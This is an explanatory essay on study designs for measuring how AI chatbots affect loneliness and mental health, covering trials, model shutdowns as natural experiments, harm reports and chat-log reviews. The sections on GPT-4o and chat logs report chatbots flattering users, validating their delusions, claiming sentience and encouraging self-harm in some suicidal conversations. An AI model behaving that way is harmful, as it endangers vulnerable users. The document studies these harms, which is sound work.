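Freezing a model doesn't keep a result current, so somebody has to repeat the trial. Harrison and colleagues show how this could work in schools. They evaluated Medly, an AI tutor for science exams, in what they call micro-randomised trials. Teachers ran the trials in their own classes, while an online platform randomised the pupils and checked and analysed the data. Each week for four weeks, some pupils did a 30-minute Medly activity and the others spent the same time revising however they liked.

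Pupils with Medly scored 13.95 out of 35 on the final test, compared with 11.39 for the others, an effect of 0.33 standard deviations (interval 0.18 to 0.48). The estimates were positive in physics (0.31), chemistry (0.32) and biology (0.52), and the differences between subjects could easily be due to chance.

Of the 929 pupils who took the first test, 644 took the second, a loss of 31%. The loss was larger in the control group (33%) than in the Medly group (28%). The test was not a standard one. Teachers checked the AI's marking, but no one independent of the trial marked the papers. Medly paid for the evaluation. Harrison and colleagues call the result preliminary.

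They argue mainly that small trials are valuable because they can be repeated, not because they are cheap. The first trial gives a provisional estimate, and later ones test whether it holds for other pupils, other schools and newer versions of the tutor. After enough trials, researchers can study how much Medly's effects vary, and why, instead of looking for a single effect. This depends on how they combine the results, which is a separate problem.

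Small trials work less well for loneliness than for exam marks. Detecting an effect of 0.33 takes about 144 people per group, but detecting one of 0.10 takes 1,570. Even Harrison and colleagues' whole sample (332 pupils in one group and 312 in the other) would have given an interval of about −0.05 to 0.25 around an estimate of 0.10. A teacher or clinician will usually learn very little from a single small trial on loneliness.

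Repeating short trials also doesn't measure long-term effects. Ten four-week trials can measure what ten model versions do in four weeks, but not what happens in week 40. If every version had almost no effect, even in people who had used AI for years, steadily accumulating harm would become less plausible, but delayed harm would still be possible.

### Adding each new version to a running trial

Starting each trial from scratch wastes months on funding, ethics approval and recruitment. Researchers could instead run one permanent trial and add new versions to it as companies release them. Medical researchers use the same idea to test a series of drugs under one protocol. For chatbots, it could work like this:

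1. The team writes one protocol, with the same outcome measures throughout, and gets ethics approval for adding versions later.
2. It recruits continuously and randomises each new participant among the versions currently in the trial and a control group.
3. When a company releases a version that differs enough to count as a new exposure, the team adds a group for it.
4. When the company withdraws a version, the team stops assigning people to it but keeps surveying those who had it.
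5. The team compares each version only with controls who joined in the same period.

The last rule is easy to neglect, because reusing old controls saves a lot of money. *Enabling Creative Exploration for Vibe Design Agents* (2026) describes a test of a new method on a live design platform that switched to a newer AI model partway through. After the switch, server errors in the control group fell from 1.303% of tasks to 0.328%. The new method's error rate was then roughly 0.38%, about 16% higher than the control group's. Compared with the controls from before the switch, the method would have appeared to cut errors by about 70%.

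Loneliness has seasons as well. In the made-up example below, one standard deviation is 10 points.

| Period | Group | Average loneliness | Difference from controls in the same period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | Controls | 40 | |
| Spring | Version A | 41 | +1 |
| Winter | Controls | 44 | |
| Winter | Version B | 44 | 0 |

Version B had no effect on loneliness, but comparing its users with the spring controls would make it seem to raise loneliness by 4 points, or 0.4 standard deviations, because everyone was lonelier in winter. Comparing the two versions directly would also make B look worse than A, although B did less harm.

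Even with the right controls, versions tested in different periods aren't fully comparable. People who join in winter may differ from those who join at other times, and the control group's own use of AI will change. By 2028, people in the control group may be talking to an AI in their phone, car and email, so a chatbot could seem harmless only because both groups get much the same exposure. The team should log the control group's AI use as carefully as everyone else's. It can also keep one frozen model with public weights in the trial permanently. Since that model stays the same, any change in its apparent effect from year to year must come from the participants, the control group or chance.

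Where possible, the team should keep assigning people to the old version for a while after the new one arrives. People in both groups then join in the same weeks, so the team can compare the versions directly. OpenAI usually keeps the old version available in ChatGPT for about 90 days after the new one arrives.

Trials of five new versions a year would need 15,700 participants, half of them controls, to detect an effect of 0.10. Trials that recruit at the same time can share controls, which reduces the number needed for two versions from 6,280 to 4,710. Leaving out minor updates would reduce the total further.

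Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If a team tests five harmless versions a year at the usual 5% threshold, it has about a 23% chance of at least one significant result (1 − 0.95⁵), assuming the tests are independent. With a 0.5% threshold, the chance falls to about 2.5%. If a result falls between the two thresholds, the team could recruit more people to that version's trial while the version is still available.

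To study slow harm, the trial also needs to keep some people in the same group for a long time. Researchers could randomly assign people to a warm or a neutral style and keep them on it for a year or more, replacing the underlying model whenever a new version comes out. This would test the style rather than any one version, but the team would have to check that the warm setting stayed equally warm with each new model. It would also expose people to possible harm for much longer than existing trials have. Hwang and colleagues recommend that study chatbots monitor for signs of harmful reliance, steer people away when the risk gets too high and alert the researchers in real time. Those safeguards would have to be the same in both groups, or the trial would be comparing safeguards as well as styles.

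## Using model updates and shutdowns as natural experiments

Companies change chatbots for millions of people at once, on dates the users don't choose. These changes complicate most studies, but they can also help establish cause. A breakup can both distress someone and push them towards a chatbot, which makes it hard to tell whether the chatbot contributed to the distress. But if OpenAI retires a model on 13 February and distress jumps among its users that week, breakups are a poor explanation because they didn't determine the date. Researchers call such an event a natural experiment because something outside people's control changes their exposure, without a researcher assigning it.

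### Interrupted time series

In the simplest design, researchers measure an outcome at regular intervals before and after an event, and check whether it departs from its earlier path. The usual equation is:

outcome = starting level + (trend × time) + change in level + (change in trend × time since the event)

The last two terms are zero until the event. Suppose average loneliness starts at 40 on a 100-point scale and rises by 0.2 points a week. After an update in week 20, loneliness jumps by 3 points and then rises by only 0.1 points a week. In week 30 it is 40 + 0.2 × 30 + 3 − 0.1 × 10 = 48. Without the update it would have been 46, so the effect is 2 points and is shrinking by 0.1 points a week.

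The design assumes that the old trend would have continued and that nothing else happened at the same time, which is a lot to assume about ChatGPT. The calendar in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) lists two new reasoning models on 16 April 2025, a shopping feature on 28 April and the reversal of the over-flattering GPT-4o update on 29 April.

### Difference-in-differences and staggered rollouts

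A comparison group helps researchers separate the effect of an update from the effects of events that touch everyone. In difference-in-differences, researchers subtract the change in an unaffected group from the change in the affected one. If users of an updated app become 3 points lonelier while users of a rival app become 1 point lonelier, the estimated effect of the update is 2 points. The groups can start at different levels, but researchers must assume that both would have changed by the same amount without the update.

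*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) used this design on Reddit posts and found that expressions of loneliness rose more among AI companion users than in three control groups. But those users chose when to start using a companion, and a bad month could have led them both to start and to post about loneliness. This is less of a problem when studying a model update, because the company chooses the date.

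Companies also release some updates in stages, so researchers can compare people who have the update with people still waiting for it. This works if the order of release is unrelated to how people's loneliness would have changed anyway. If the company chooses accounts at random, the rollout is effectively a randomised trial, but if paying users go first, they may differ from free users in ways that affect their loneliness.

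When an update is rolled out in stages, comparing new recipients with people who already have it can hide a slow harm. Suppose the update makes people lonelier by 1 point a month for as long as they have it. Group A gets it in January and group B in March. Between March and April both groups become 1 point lonelier, so a researcher who uses A as the comparison for B will find no effect. Only people who haven't yet received the update are a safe comparison group, and no such people remain once the rollout is complete.

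### Replika, February 2023

The companion app Replika let paying users engage in erotic role-play. On 3 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, citing minors' access to sexual content. Replika then removed the role-play feature worldwide without warning. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023.

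The share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points after the removal. It had fallen by 1 point around the same date in 2022, so the difference-in-differences estimate is 12 points. Posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 of 3,072 (0.13%) to 63 of 9,721 (0.65%).

This is good evidence that the removal upset people on the forums, but much weaker evidence about the mental health of Replika's users. The number of posts per day quadrupled, so many of the later ones may have come from people who showed up to complain. De Freitas and colleagues accept that the study can't establish causation. They also ran an experiment in which 320 users of companion apps imagined an update. Those told their companion had turned cold expected to mourn more than those told nothing had changed (51 against 8 on a 100-point scale), and the option to revert lowered the 51 to 39. That experiment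 was randomised, but imagined grief may differ from real grief.

The negative shift lasted nearly a month, until the data ended. On 24 March Replika restored the feature for people who had signed up before February. Researchers could have compared them with newer users to see whether distress fell when the old companion returned, but the study ended too early.

### GPT-4o, 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, OpenAI released a more flattering version of GPT-4o and withdrew it four days later. This could have been an excellent natural experiment, because an effect that appeared with the update and disappeared with its withdrawal would be hard to attribute to anything else. But no published study seems to have surveyed the same users before, during and after those four days.

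Researchers paid more attention when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o on 7 August 2025. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 posts with the hashtag #keep4o, written by 381 accounts over nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, and 13% described depending on it for practical work. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) examined 150 posts from two days and found more attachment in Japanese posts than in English ones. Neither study measured wellbeing, and because the hashtag began with the withdrawal, there are no earlier #keep4o posts for comparison.

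*Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) used an interrupted time series to compare sentiment before and after a model release on a Reddit forum for people with AI partners. The immediate change was small. Sentiment had been slowly improving, but after the release it worsened about twice as fast as it had been improving.

This could be a sign of slowly growing harm, but there are at least two other explanations. In late September OpenAI began switching some sensitive conversations to a different model, so the later trend reflects more than one change. The team also collected the forum's top-rated and newest posts between October and December, so the earlier period probably contains more of the popular posts and fewer everyday ones.

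*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts that OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days for paying users. A panel study already running could have compared them with free users, who lost the same model and didn't get it back.

The final retirement came on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. By then, only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used GPT-4o every day, which Fortune (2026) estimated at about 100,000 people. If every one of them became one standard deviation lonelier, average loneliness across all daily users would rise by only about 0.001 standard deviations. A general survey would miss that, so researchers would have to recruit GPT-4o users specifically. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) classified 61,846 #keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026 by what people wanted and why, but it also did not measure their wellbeing.

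It is also unclear what these users lost. Many said the newer models lacked empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) scored 2,100 replies to emotionally difficult conversations and found no significant difference in empathy between GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. However, it didn't test GPT-5 itself or its successors, which replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default. Outsiders can no longer settle this by testing the version people mourned. Wu notes that OpenAI removed the ChatGPT version of GPT-4o from its developer service on 17 February, and that the newest fixed copy dates from November 2024.

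### Character.AI, November 2025

In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s. It first limited them to two hours a day, then removed access on 25 November. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, studied posts about endings on five Reddit forums and report that several users described the ban as "absolute hell". In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), some users supported protections for minors but described a total ban as the loss of something that helped them cope. These accounts justify studying such bans carefully, but they can't show how the average teenager fared, because teenagers who were relieved to stop had less reason to post.

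The age limit allows a natural comparison. Researchers could have followed users aged 16 and 17 and users aged 18 and 19, who kept their access, and compared how each group changed, but none of these studies did.

Even then, some minors would have been in the wrong group. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) notes that young people could easily sign up with a false age. If 40% of the affected teenagers kept access, a true effect of 0.10 standard deviations would look like 0.06.

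### Nineteen disruptions together

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 30 disruptions that occurred on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. They include the Replika, GPT-4o and Character.AI cases, and less famous ones such as Character.AI's switch to a model called PipSqueak 2, after which users complained that characters had become repetitive and no longer acted like themselves.

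For 19 of the events, the team ran a joint interrupted time series analysis on 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments, from 90 days before each disruption to 14 days after. Forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa served as controls for wider changes in mood. Software classified each post for signs of states such as anxiety and loneliness.

| Expression in posts | Immediate change in odds, average event | 95% interval |
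|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | +10.1% | +0.3% to +20.6% |
| Stress | +5.8% | +0.2% to +11.9% |
| Suicidal expression | +11.5% | −1.2% to +25.3% |

After the disruptions that removed or restricted something people relied on for the relationship, the odds of suicidal expression immediately rose by a further 46% on top of any change that followed the other disruptions. When the company offered no help with the transition, such as a way to export conversations, the odds of lonely posts initially rose by a further 49% compared with disruptions where it did. That gap then shrank by 3.8% a day, fast enough to close in about ten days. This suggests that people adjusted, but the gap could also have shrunk because the most upset users stopped posting.

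The pooled result is more convincing than any single case, because an unrelated news story is unlikely to coincide with every disruption. But except for shutdowns and other losses of access, the catalogue included only events that users had visibly objected to, so the averages are little guide to the effects of a typical update. The classifiers rely on word patterns, so they could misclassify a post about a company "killing" a chatbot. Fourteen days is also too short to learn much about slow harm.

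### Telling grief from earlier harm

Suppose a companion app shuts down and its users' average distress jumps from 30 to 38 on a 100-point scale. The app may have done no harm, and people miss it. It may instead have been raising their distress by 4 points all along, a harm that fades by a point a month once they stop using it. Or users may have let friendships lapse while they had the app, and now have neither the app nor the friendships. In the table, grief over losing the app halves every month. It accounts for all 8 points of the jump in the first two cases and for 4 points in the third.

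| Months after shutdown | Grief alone | Grief, plus earlier harm that heals | Grief, plus friendships lost earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38 | 38 | 38 |
| 1 | 34 | 33 | 36 |
| 2 | 32 | 30 | 35 |
| 3 | 31 | 28 | 34.5 |
| 6 | 30.1 | 26.1 | 34.1 |

If the shutdown causes only grief, people return to where they were before it. If the app was doing harm that heals, they end up better off than before the shutdown. If they lost friendships because of the app, they stay worse off. After two weeks, the averages for these three cases would all lie between about 35 and 37, so a study with a 14-day window could hardly tell them apart. After six months, they would be 4 points apart.

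The third path could also mean that the app was helping. Someone who had no friends to begin with and felt less lonely because of the app would also stay worse off after losing it. Only data from before people started using the app can distinguish these cases, which is another reason to enrol people early.

The table also simplifies how people grieve. Poonsiriwong and colleagues draw on a model in which mourners alternate between facing a loss and getting on with life. They also found that users who thought a change could be reversed got stuck in repeated attempts to fix their companion. Because GPT-4o had already come back once, its users had good reason to hope it would return again, so their distress might have lasted longer than distress after a permanent shutdown.

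### Why slow effects are hard to see

Sudden changes to a model are useful for detecting sudden effects. Slow harm would appear mainly as a change in trend, which researchers have little time to detect before the next update. Suppose a new version doubles the rate at which AI makes people lonelier, from 0.02 to 0.04 standard deviations a year. If the company replaces it after ten weeks, the extra harm is 0.02 × 10 ÷ 52, or about 0.004 standard deviations. Detecting that would take about a million people in each group.

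Permanent shutdowns and bans give researchers more time, but users may switch services instead of stopping. Many of the people Lee and colleagues interviewed rebuilt their companions on rival services such as Claude or Grok. If most users of a harmful app do this, their distress will return to 30 and researchers won't see the harm. Researchers need to ask where users went and keep those who switched in the main analysis, because people who can give up chatbots altogether probably differ from those who can't.

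News coverage often appears on the same day as the change. It can upset people directly and prompt a surge of harm reports largely unrelated to how many people were harmed. Users of a rival companion app are a good comparison group because they read the same news but keep their companion. They may still worry that they will lose theirs next, which would make the effect of the shutdown look smaller than it is.

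### What to have ready before the next update

Most of these cases went to waste because nobody was measuring the right people beforehand. A team that wants to use the next one needs the following in place:

1. **A running panel.** It should include heavy users, users of rival products and people on both sides of any age limit. Monthly surveys on a fixed date would have missed the April 2025 episode, so the team should spread them out. With 3,500 people who each answer once every four weeks on a randomly chosen day, about 125 answer every day. Four days would then give 500 answers, enough to estimate average loneliness to within about 0.09 standard deviations.
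2. **Version tags.** The team needs session logs that identify each person's version, plus a behaviour profile and archived replies for each one.
3. **Two dates for every event.** People may react to the announcement, so the "before" period has to end there. The date when the change took effect needs its own term in the equation.
4. **A registered analysis plan.** It should name the main outcome, the comparison group, the length of follow-up (at least six months) and the path that each explanation predicts. Otherwise researchers can pick whichever window shows an effect.

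The study plan can leave the product and dates blank until a company announces an update or shutdown. Ethics approval has to be in place before the announcement, because two weeks' notice, which is what OpenAI gave for GPT-4o, is too short to get it.

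## Collecting and checking reports of harm after release

Most cohort studies and trials of chatbots include a few thousand people at most, and they measure only the harms that researchers thought to ask about. If a new model version triggered delusions in one user in 20,000, a trial with 2,000 participants would probably include no cases, but there would be 50,000 among a billion users. Drug regulators have the same problem. The trials that companies run before a medicine's approval are too small to reveal rare side effects, so regulators keep collecting reports from doctors and patients for as long as the medicine is on sale.

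| Step | Medicines | AI chatbots so far |
|---|---|---|
| Collect voluntary reports | Doctors, patients and companies tell a regulator about suspected side effects | Mostly support groups, journalists and lawyers collect accounts |
| Screen for signals | Software looks for problems that people report unusually often with one medicine | Incident databases mostly count news stories |
| Review the cases | Medical staff judge whether the medicine is a plausible cause | Researchers have read some reports and chat logs |
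| Test in a known population | Researchers compare users with non-users in prescription and health records | Hardly possible yet, because health records rarely mention AI use |

A signal is a pattern in the reports that suggests a possible harm and needs a proper test. Reports alone can't show how often the harm happens, because people don't file reports when a medicine causes no trouble. Researchers need data on everyone who took the medicine to measure that.

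### Who sends in reports

The closest thing chatbots have to a drug regulator's reporting scheme is probably a web form on the site of the Human Line Project, a support group for people who believe AI has harmed their mental health. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues analysed the form's responses from between August 2025 and February 2026 in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (2026). After removing duplicates and responses with too little detail, they had 185 reports, 95 from the people affected and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others.

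Pairs of clinicians coded each report. They found descriptions consistent with delusions in 102 reports (55%), most often the belief that an AI was conscious. In 50 of these, the chatbot had reportedly validated the person's beliefs. Isolation was described in 57% of all reports, relationship breakdown in 33% and job loss in 17%. Four reports described a suicide. Among the 64 reports that included a length of use, the median was 12 months.

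None of these percentages applies to chatbot users in general. People filled in the form because they already blamed a chatbot, and nobody could verify their diagnoses. Morrin and colleagues call the work "preliminary signal detection" and draw no conclusion about cause.

The questions on the form also affected the results. Only 9% of second-hand reports mentioned an earlier psychiatric diagnosis, compared with 55% of first-hand ones, but the form for relatives and friends had no question about this. It did include a direct question about whether the person had become isolated, and isolation was 54 percentage points more common in second-hand reports. A regulator designing a form for AI harms should ask everyone the same questions, including some about other possible causes.

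News coverage is even more selective. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) covers 71 articles about 36 cases, found through Google News. Of the 61 articles with a clear outcome, 35 were about a suicide and 12 about a psychiatric admission. Lawsuits seem to drive much of the coverage, probably because they give journalists documents and named people to write about. Of the 45 articles with information on legal action, 42 mentioned a lawsuit. Only four of the 71 articles explicitly mentioned that something other than the chatbot might explain what happened.

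Deaths made up 19 of 21 articles about minors but 17 of 35 about adults. These figures count articles, so a death that ten newspapers covered counts ten times. The difference reflects which cases newspapers choose to cover and is not evidence that chatbots are more dangerous for minors.

### Screening for signals

Drug regulators receive far more reports than anyone could read closely, so they use software to find unusual patterns. One standard tool is the proportional reporting ratio:

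ratio = (share of reports on this product that mention the problem) ÷ (share of reports on all other products that mention it)

Here is a hypothetical example for delusions.

| | Reports mentioning delusions | All reports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chatbot | 40 | 200 | 20% |
| All other chatbots | 60 | 1,000 | 6% |

The ratio is 20 ÷ 6, or about 3.3. Its 95% confidence interval is about 2.3 to 4.8, so chance is a poor explanation. A common rule in drug safety flags a ratio of at least 2 that rests on three or more reports and passes a test for chance. The ratio is useful because it can be calculated without knowing how many people use each product.

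This ratio is easily distorted, however. Suppose a newspaper runs a story about this chatbot and delusions, and 40 more people who had delusions months ago send in reports. Now 80 of 240 reports mention delusions, and the ratio rises to 5.6, although the chatbot is no more dangerous than before. The ratio can also fall when the chatbot is no safer. If the company instead withdraws a popular model and 200 grieving users complain, only 40 of 400 reports mention delusions. The ratio drops to 1.7, and the software no longer flags delusions.

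A harm that all chatbots share is even harder to find this way. If every chatbot triggered delusions equally often, and people reported them equally often, every product's ratio would be about 1. The ratio can help compare versions, but it can't show the effect of having access to AI.

The dates in the Human Line reports show a pattern that is hard to interpret. Only 86 of the 185 reports gave a start date for the harm, and most of those harms began between April and September 2025. OpenAI released its over-flattering version of GPT-4o in April, and Morrin and colleagues note that it also extended ChatGPT's memory across conversations that month. Either change could have contributed to the pattern, but so could growth in the number of users or the timing of the form, which opened in August 2025, when problems from that spring and summer were fresh in people's minds.

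A screening team could reduce the effect of publicity by logging major news stories and recalculating the ratio using only reports that arrived before each one. This would exclude some real cases, but a signal that appears before the news coverage is more trustworthy.

### Why reports miss common, slow conditions

Voluntary reports work best for harms that are rare and striking. Doctors connected thalidomide with birth defects partly because babies with such severely shortened limbs were otherwise very rare. The painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, raised the risk of heart attacks, but those are common among older people, who also take a lot of painkillers. A doctor who saw a heart attack therefore had little reason to suspect the drug. Clinical trials provided the decisive evidence, and the manufacturer withdrew the drug in 2004.

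Depression is more like a heart attack than a birth defect caused by thalidomide. Suppose a chatbot doubles the risk of delusions and raises the risk of depression by 10%. The made-up figures below are for a million users over a year.

| | Delusions | Depression |
|---|---|---|
| Cases without the chatbot | 100 | 100,000 |
| Cases with the chatbot | 200 | 110,000 |
| Extra cases | 100 | 10,000 |
| Share of cases that anyone reports | 1 in 20 | 1 in 10,000 |
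| Reports | 10 | 11 |

The chatbot causes 100 times as many extra cases of depression as of delusions, but the regulator receives about the same number of reports of each. This difference in reporting rates is plausible because a psychiatrist whose patient believes ChatGPT is a god will probably ask about ChatGPT, whereas few doctors would think to ask a depressed patient about it. The depression reports would also look weak on review, because ten out of eleven depressed users would have become depressed anyway.

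Slow harms are harder to detect because people tend to suspect a cause when something happens soon after it, and a gradual loss of friends has no clear date to report. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, an article on chatbots and mental health, lists compulsive use, disrupted sleep and withdrawal from other people as harms that can occur even when the chatbot writes nothing overtly unsafe. Such cases probably stay out of the news because there is no shocking reply to show. Of the 61 news articles for which Chung and colleagues recorded the main evidence, 34 relied mainly on chat logs or screenshots.

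Of the 36 articles that gave the timing, 20 placed the outcome within 48 hours of AI use. This doesn't show that chatbots mainly do sudden harm, because anyone who uses a chatbot every day will have used it in the 48 hours before a crisis, whatever the cause.

A lack of reports about loneliness or depression is therefore almost no reassurance. Researchers have to look for those harms with cohorts and trials.

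### Reviewing the cases

When reviewers assess a possible drug side effect, they ask whether the symptom began after the patient took the medicine, eased when the patient stopped, and came back when the patient started again, and whether anything else could explain it. They then rate the link, for example as probable, possible or unlikely.

Chat logs give people reviewing chatbot cases a big advantage because they may contain every word the person received. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) obtained logs from 19 people whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them psychologically. The logs contained 391,562 messages, so the team had a language model check each one against a list of 28 behaviours.

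The software marked 15.5% of the users' messages as delusional. The chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages. Conversations went on more than twice as long after a message from either side expressing romantic interest as they did after other messages. Users expressed suicidal thoughts in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56% of these cases, and encouraged or helped with self-harm in about 10%.

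These logs help show what a delusional spiral looks like, but they are much weaker evidence of its causes. The team left out logs with no sign of delusions and had no comparison group of ordinary users. Flattery was very common in the logs, but it may be nearly as common in conversations that do no harm. Romantic messages may prolong conversations, or people already absorbed in one may be more likely to write them.

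The annotations also contain errors. In a sample of 560 checks, the software agreed with the majority of human raters 78% of the time. Two researchers read every message it had flagged as suicidal or violent, and confirmed 69 of the 81 suicidal ones but only 82 of the 133 violent ones. Automatic flags are therefore useful for deciding what a person should read first, but not for counting harms without human checks. It is also difficult to find enough people to do the reading. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing content in millions of ChatGPT messages. A regulator would probably learn more from a thorough review of a random sample of flagged cases than from a hurried look at all of them.

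Even experts can disagree about the same report. In the Human Line data, the paired clinicians agreed on whether delusions were present for 71% of reports, and a third rater settled the rest. A standard case definition would help. Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026), in *An Echo Chamber of One*, discuss whether "AI psychosis" should become a recognised condition, partly so that regulators could log cases as they log the side effects of medicines. They also warn that the name implies a cause nobody has established, and that a focus on psychosis could draw attention away from other harms. A regulator could avoid most of this problem by recording symptoms and AI use separately, without assuming that one caused the other.

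Reports should leave the question of cause open because many cases have several possible causes. The case report *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes the chatbot as one of several interacting factors and not the primary cause. A form with a single box for "AI involved" could not record that distinction.

### Looking for cases in Danish psychiatric records

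To avoid relying on self-selected reports, the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard and two colleagues searched the records of the psychiatric service for Denmark's central region, which has about 1.4 million residents (Petrova, 2026, *AI and mental health*). The records contained more than ten million clinical notes on nearly 54,000 patients treated between September 2022 and June 2025. The team searched for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty common misspellings of "ChatGPT", which they got by asking ChatGPT.

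The search found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two of the researchers read the notes independently and resolved disagreements through discussion. They judged that chatbot use may have harmed 38 patients. Worsened delusions were the most common problem, with 11 cases. In six others, the chatbot seemed to worsen suicidal thoughts or the patient had asked it about ways to self-harm, and five patients with eating disorders had used chatbots to fixate on calories. The team also found that 32 patients had used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as learning about their symptoms or easing loneliness, and 20 had used them for practical tasks.

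The share of patients harmed by chatbots can't be calculated from these records. The 38 cases are 0.07% of the 54,000 patients, but doctors in this service did not routinely ask about AI, so the 38 are only those who happened to mention it to someone who then wrote it down. The search terms would also have missed a patient whose notes mentioned only Gemini or Replika. Both problems make the figure too low. But the notes can't show that a chatbot caused any of the 38 cases, and some of these patients might have got worse without one. The 54,000 also include an unknown number of people who never used a chatbot.

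Dividing 38 by the 126 patients whose notes mentioned chatbots gives 30%, which is no better, because staff are more likely to write about a patient's chatbot use when it worries them.

The number of notes describing possible harm rose over the period. Østergaard says in Aarhus University's *New research* that greater awareness among staff probably explains part of the rise. He also thinks the cases are "the tip of the iceberg", which is plausible but can't be checked with these data. A hospital could learn much more by asking every new patient the same few questions about AI use.

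Caveats like these can disappear as a finding spreads. The OECD's incident monitor has an AI-generated entry, *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients*, that presents the study as evidence of "realized harm" and classifies it as an incident. A count of the monitor's entries would therefore include a signal as an established harm.

### What OpenAI's figures can show

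OpenAI can count its users, which outside researchers can't, and in October 2025 it estimated how many showed signs of crisis in a given week. *OpenAI enhances ChatGPT’s responses to mental health concerns* gives the shares as 0.07% for possible psychosis or mania, 0.15% for possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% for heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Au Yeung and colleagues calculate that, with 800 million weekly users, this is about 560,000 people with possible psychosis or mania and 1.2 million with signs of suicidal planning. They note that nobody outside the company has validated the figures.

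ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). If the shares had stayed the same, they would amount to at least 700,000 and 1.5 million users. But OpenAI had replaced its default model several times in between, so the shares may well have changed. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) notes that OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use in October 2026. Regular reports with the same measures each time would be far more useful than occasional ones.

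The 2025 figures show how many people in apparent crisis talk to ChatGPT, not how many it has harmed. Many would have been in crisis anyway, and the conversation may have helped some of them. The 0.07% for psychosis or mania matches the Danish figure (38 cases divided by 54,000) only by coincidence. The first covers a week of symptoms among all users, while the second covers nearly three years of suspected harms among psychiatric patients.

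The yearly share is also hard to estimate from the weekly figures. It would still be 0.15% if the same people showed suicidal signs every week, but 52 × 0.15%, or 7.8%, if they were different people every week.

Small errors matter a lot when the behavior being measured is rare. Suppose the true weekly share of users showing suicidal planning is 0.10%, and the software catches all of them but also wrongly flags one in 2,000 of the other users. OpenAI would report 0.15%, and a third of the people it counted would not be in crisis.

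Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that a raw count of incidents mixes up how readily people report harm, how many people use AI, and how often a use leads to harm. As an example, they used OpenAI's figures to estimate whether chatbots are becoming safer. They defined harm as a conversation in which an American asks for support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encourages these thoughts or fails to discourage them.

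| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 times as many |
| Estimated conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Harmful responses per conversation | 60% | 33% | Nearly halved |

The estimates suggest that the average conversation became safer while the total number of harmful responses rose, although the database alone would give the impression that chatbots were rapidly becoming more dangerous. But the estimates are rough. Mengesha and colleagues applied OpenAI's 0.15% to every chatbot in both years, and after allowing for uncertainty they put the probability that use rose while harm per conversation fell at only 59%. They also counted harmful responses rather than people who came to harm. And a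 comparison of whole years can't detect a brief problem such as the April 2025 version of GPT-4o.

The separation of use from risk is still worth copying. For slow harms, though, researchers would need to measure use by how many people had accumulated a given amount of exposure, such as 500 hours with warm, flattering versions, rather than by the number of conversations.

### Comparing people with themselves

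After a signal passes review, drug researchers test it in data that cover a whole population, often by following people from their first prescription. Even if researchers could link ChatGPT logs to hospital records, heavy users would still differ from light users in ways the records don't capture, such as personality or childhood experiences.

A self-controlled case series avoids this problem by comparing different periods in the same person's life. Researchers developed it to study vaccines, which people receive on a known day and which usually cause any reaction within weeks. For chatbots it could work as follows:

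1. Find people who had the event, such as a hospital admission for mania, and get their chat logs for the surrounding year.
2. Mark the weeks when the event would be more likely if the suspicion is correct, such as weeks of very heavy use.
3. Compare the rate of events in those weeks with the rate in the same people's other weeks.

Suppose 100 people were each admitted once during a year, and each had four weeks of very heavy use. Twenty of the admissions fell in those four weeks and 80 in the other 48 weeks.

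| Weeks | Admissions | Person-weeks | Rate per person-week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very heavy use | 20 | 100 × 4 = 400 | 0.050 |
| All other weeks | 80 | 100 × 48 = 4,800 | 0.017 |

The rate is three times as high during weeks of heavy use. Anything that stays the same over the year, such as a person's genes or upbringing, can't explain the difference. The method needs data only on people who had the event, so a hospital could start with patients who agree to share their logs.

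Comparing people with themselves doesn't account for things that change during the year. A breakup, for example, could lead to both heavy use and an admission. Reverse causation is a particular worry with mania, because someone who is becoming manic may stop sleeping and talk to a chatbot all night. To get around this, researchers could start the weeks marked as exposed on the date of a model update, as in a natural experiment, and use people on other products as a comparison. The standard method also assumes that the event doesn't affect later exposure, so researchers need to modify it to study suicide, after which there is no more use to observe.

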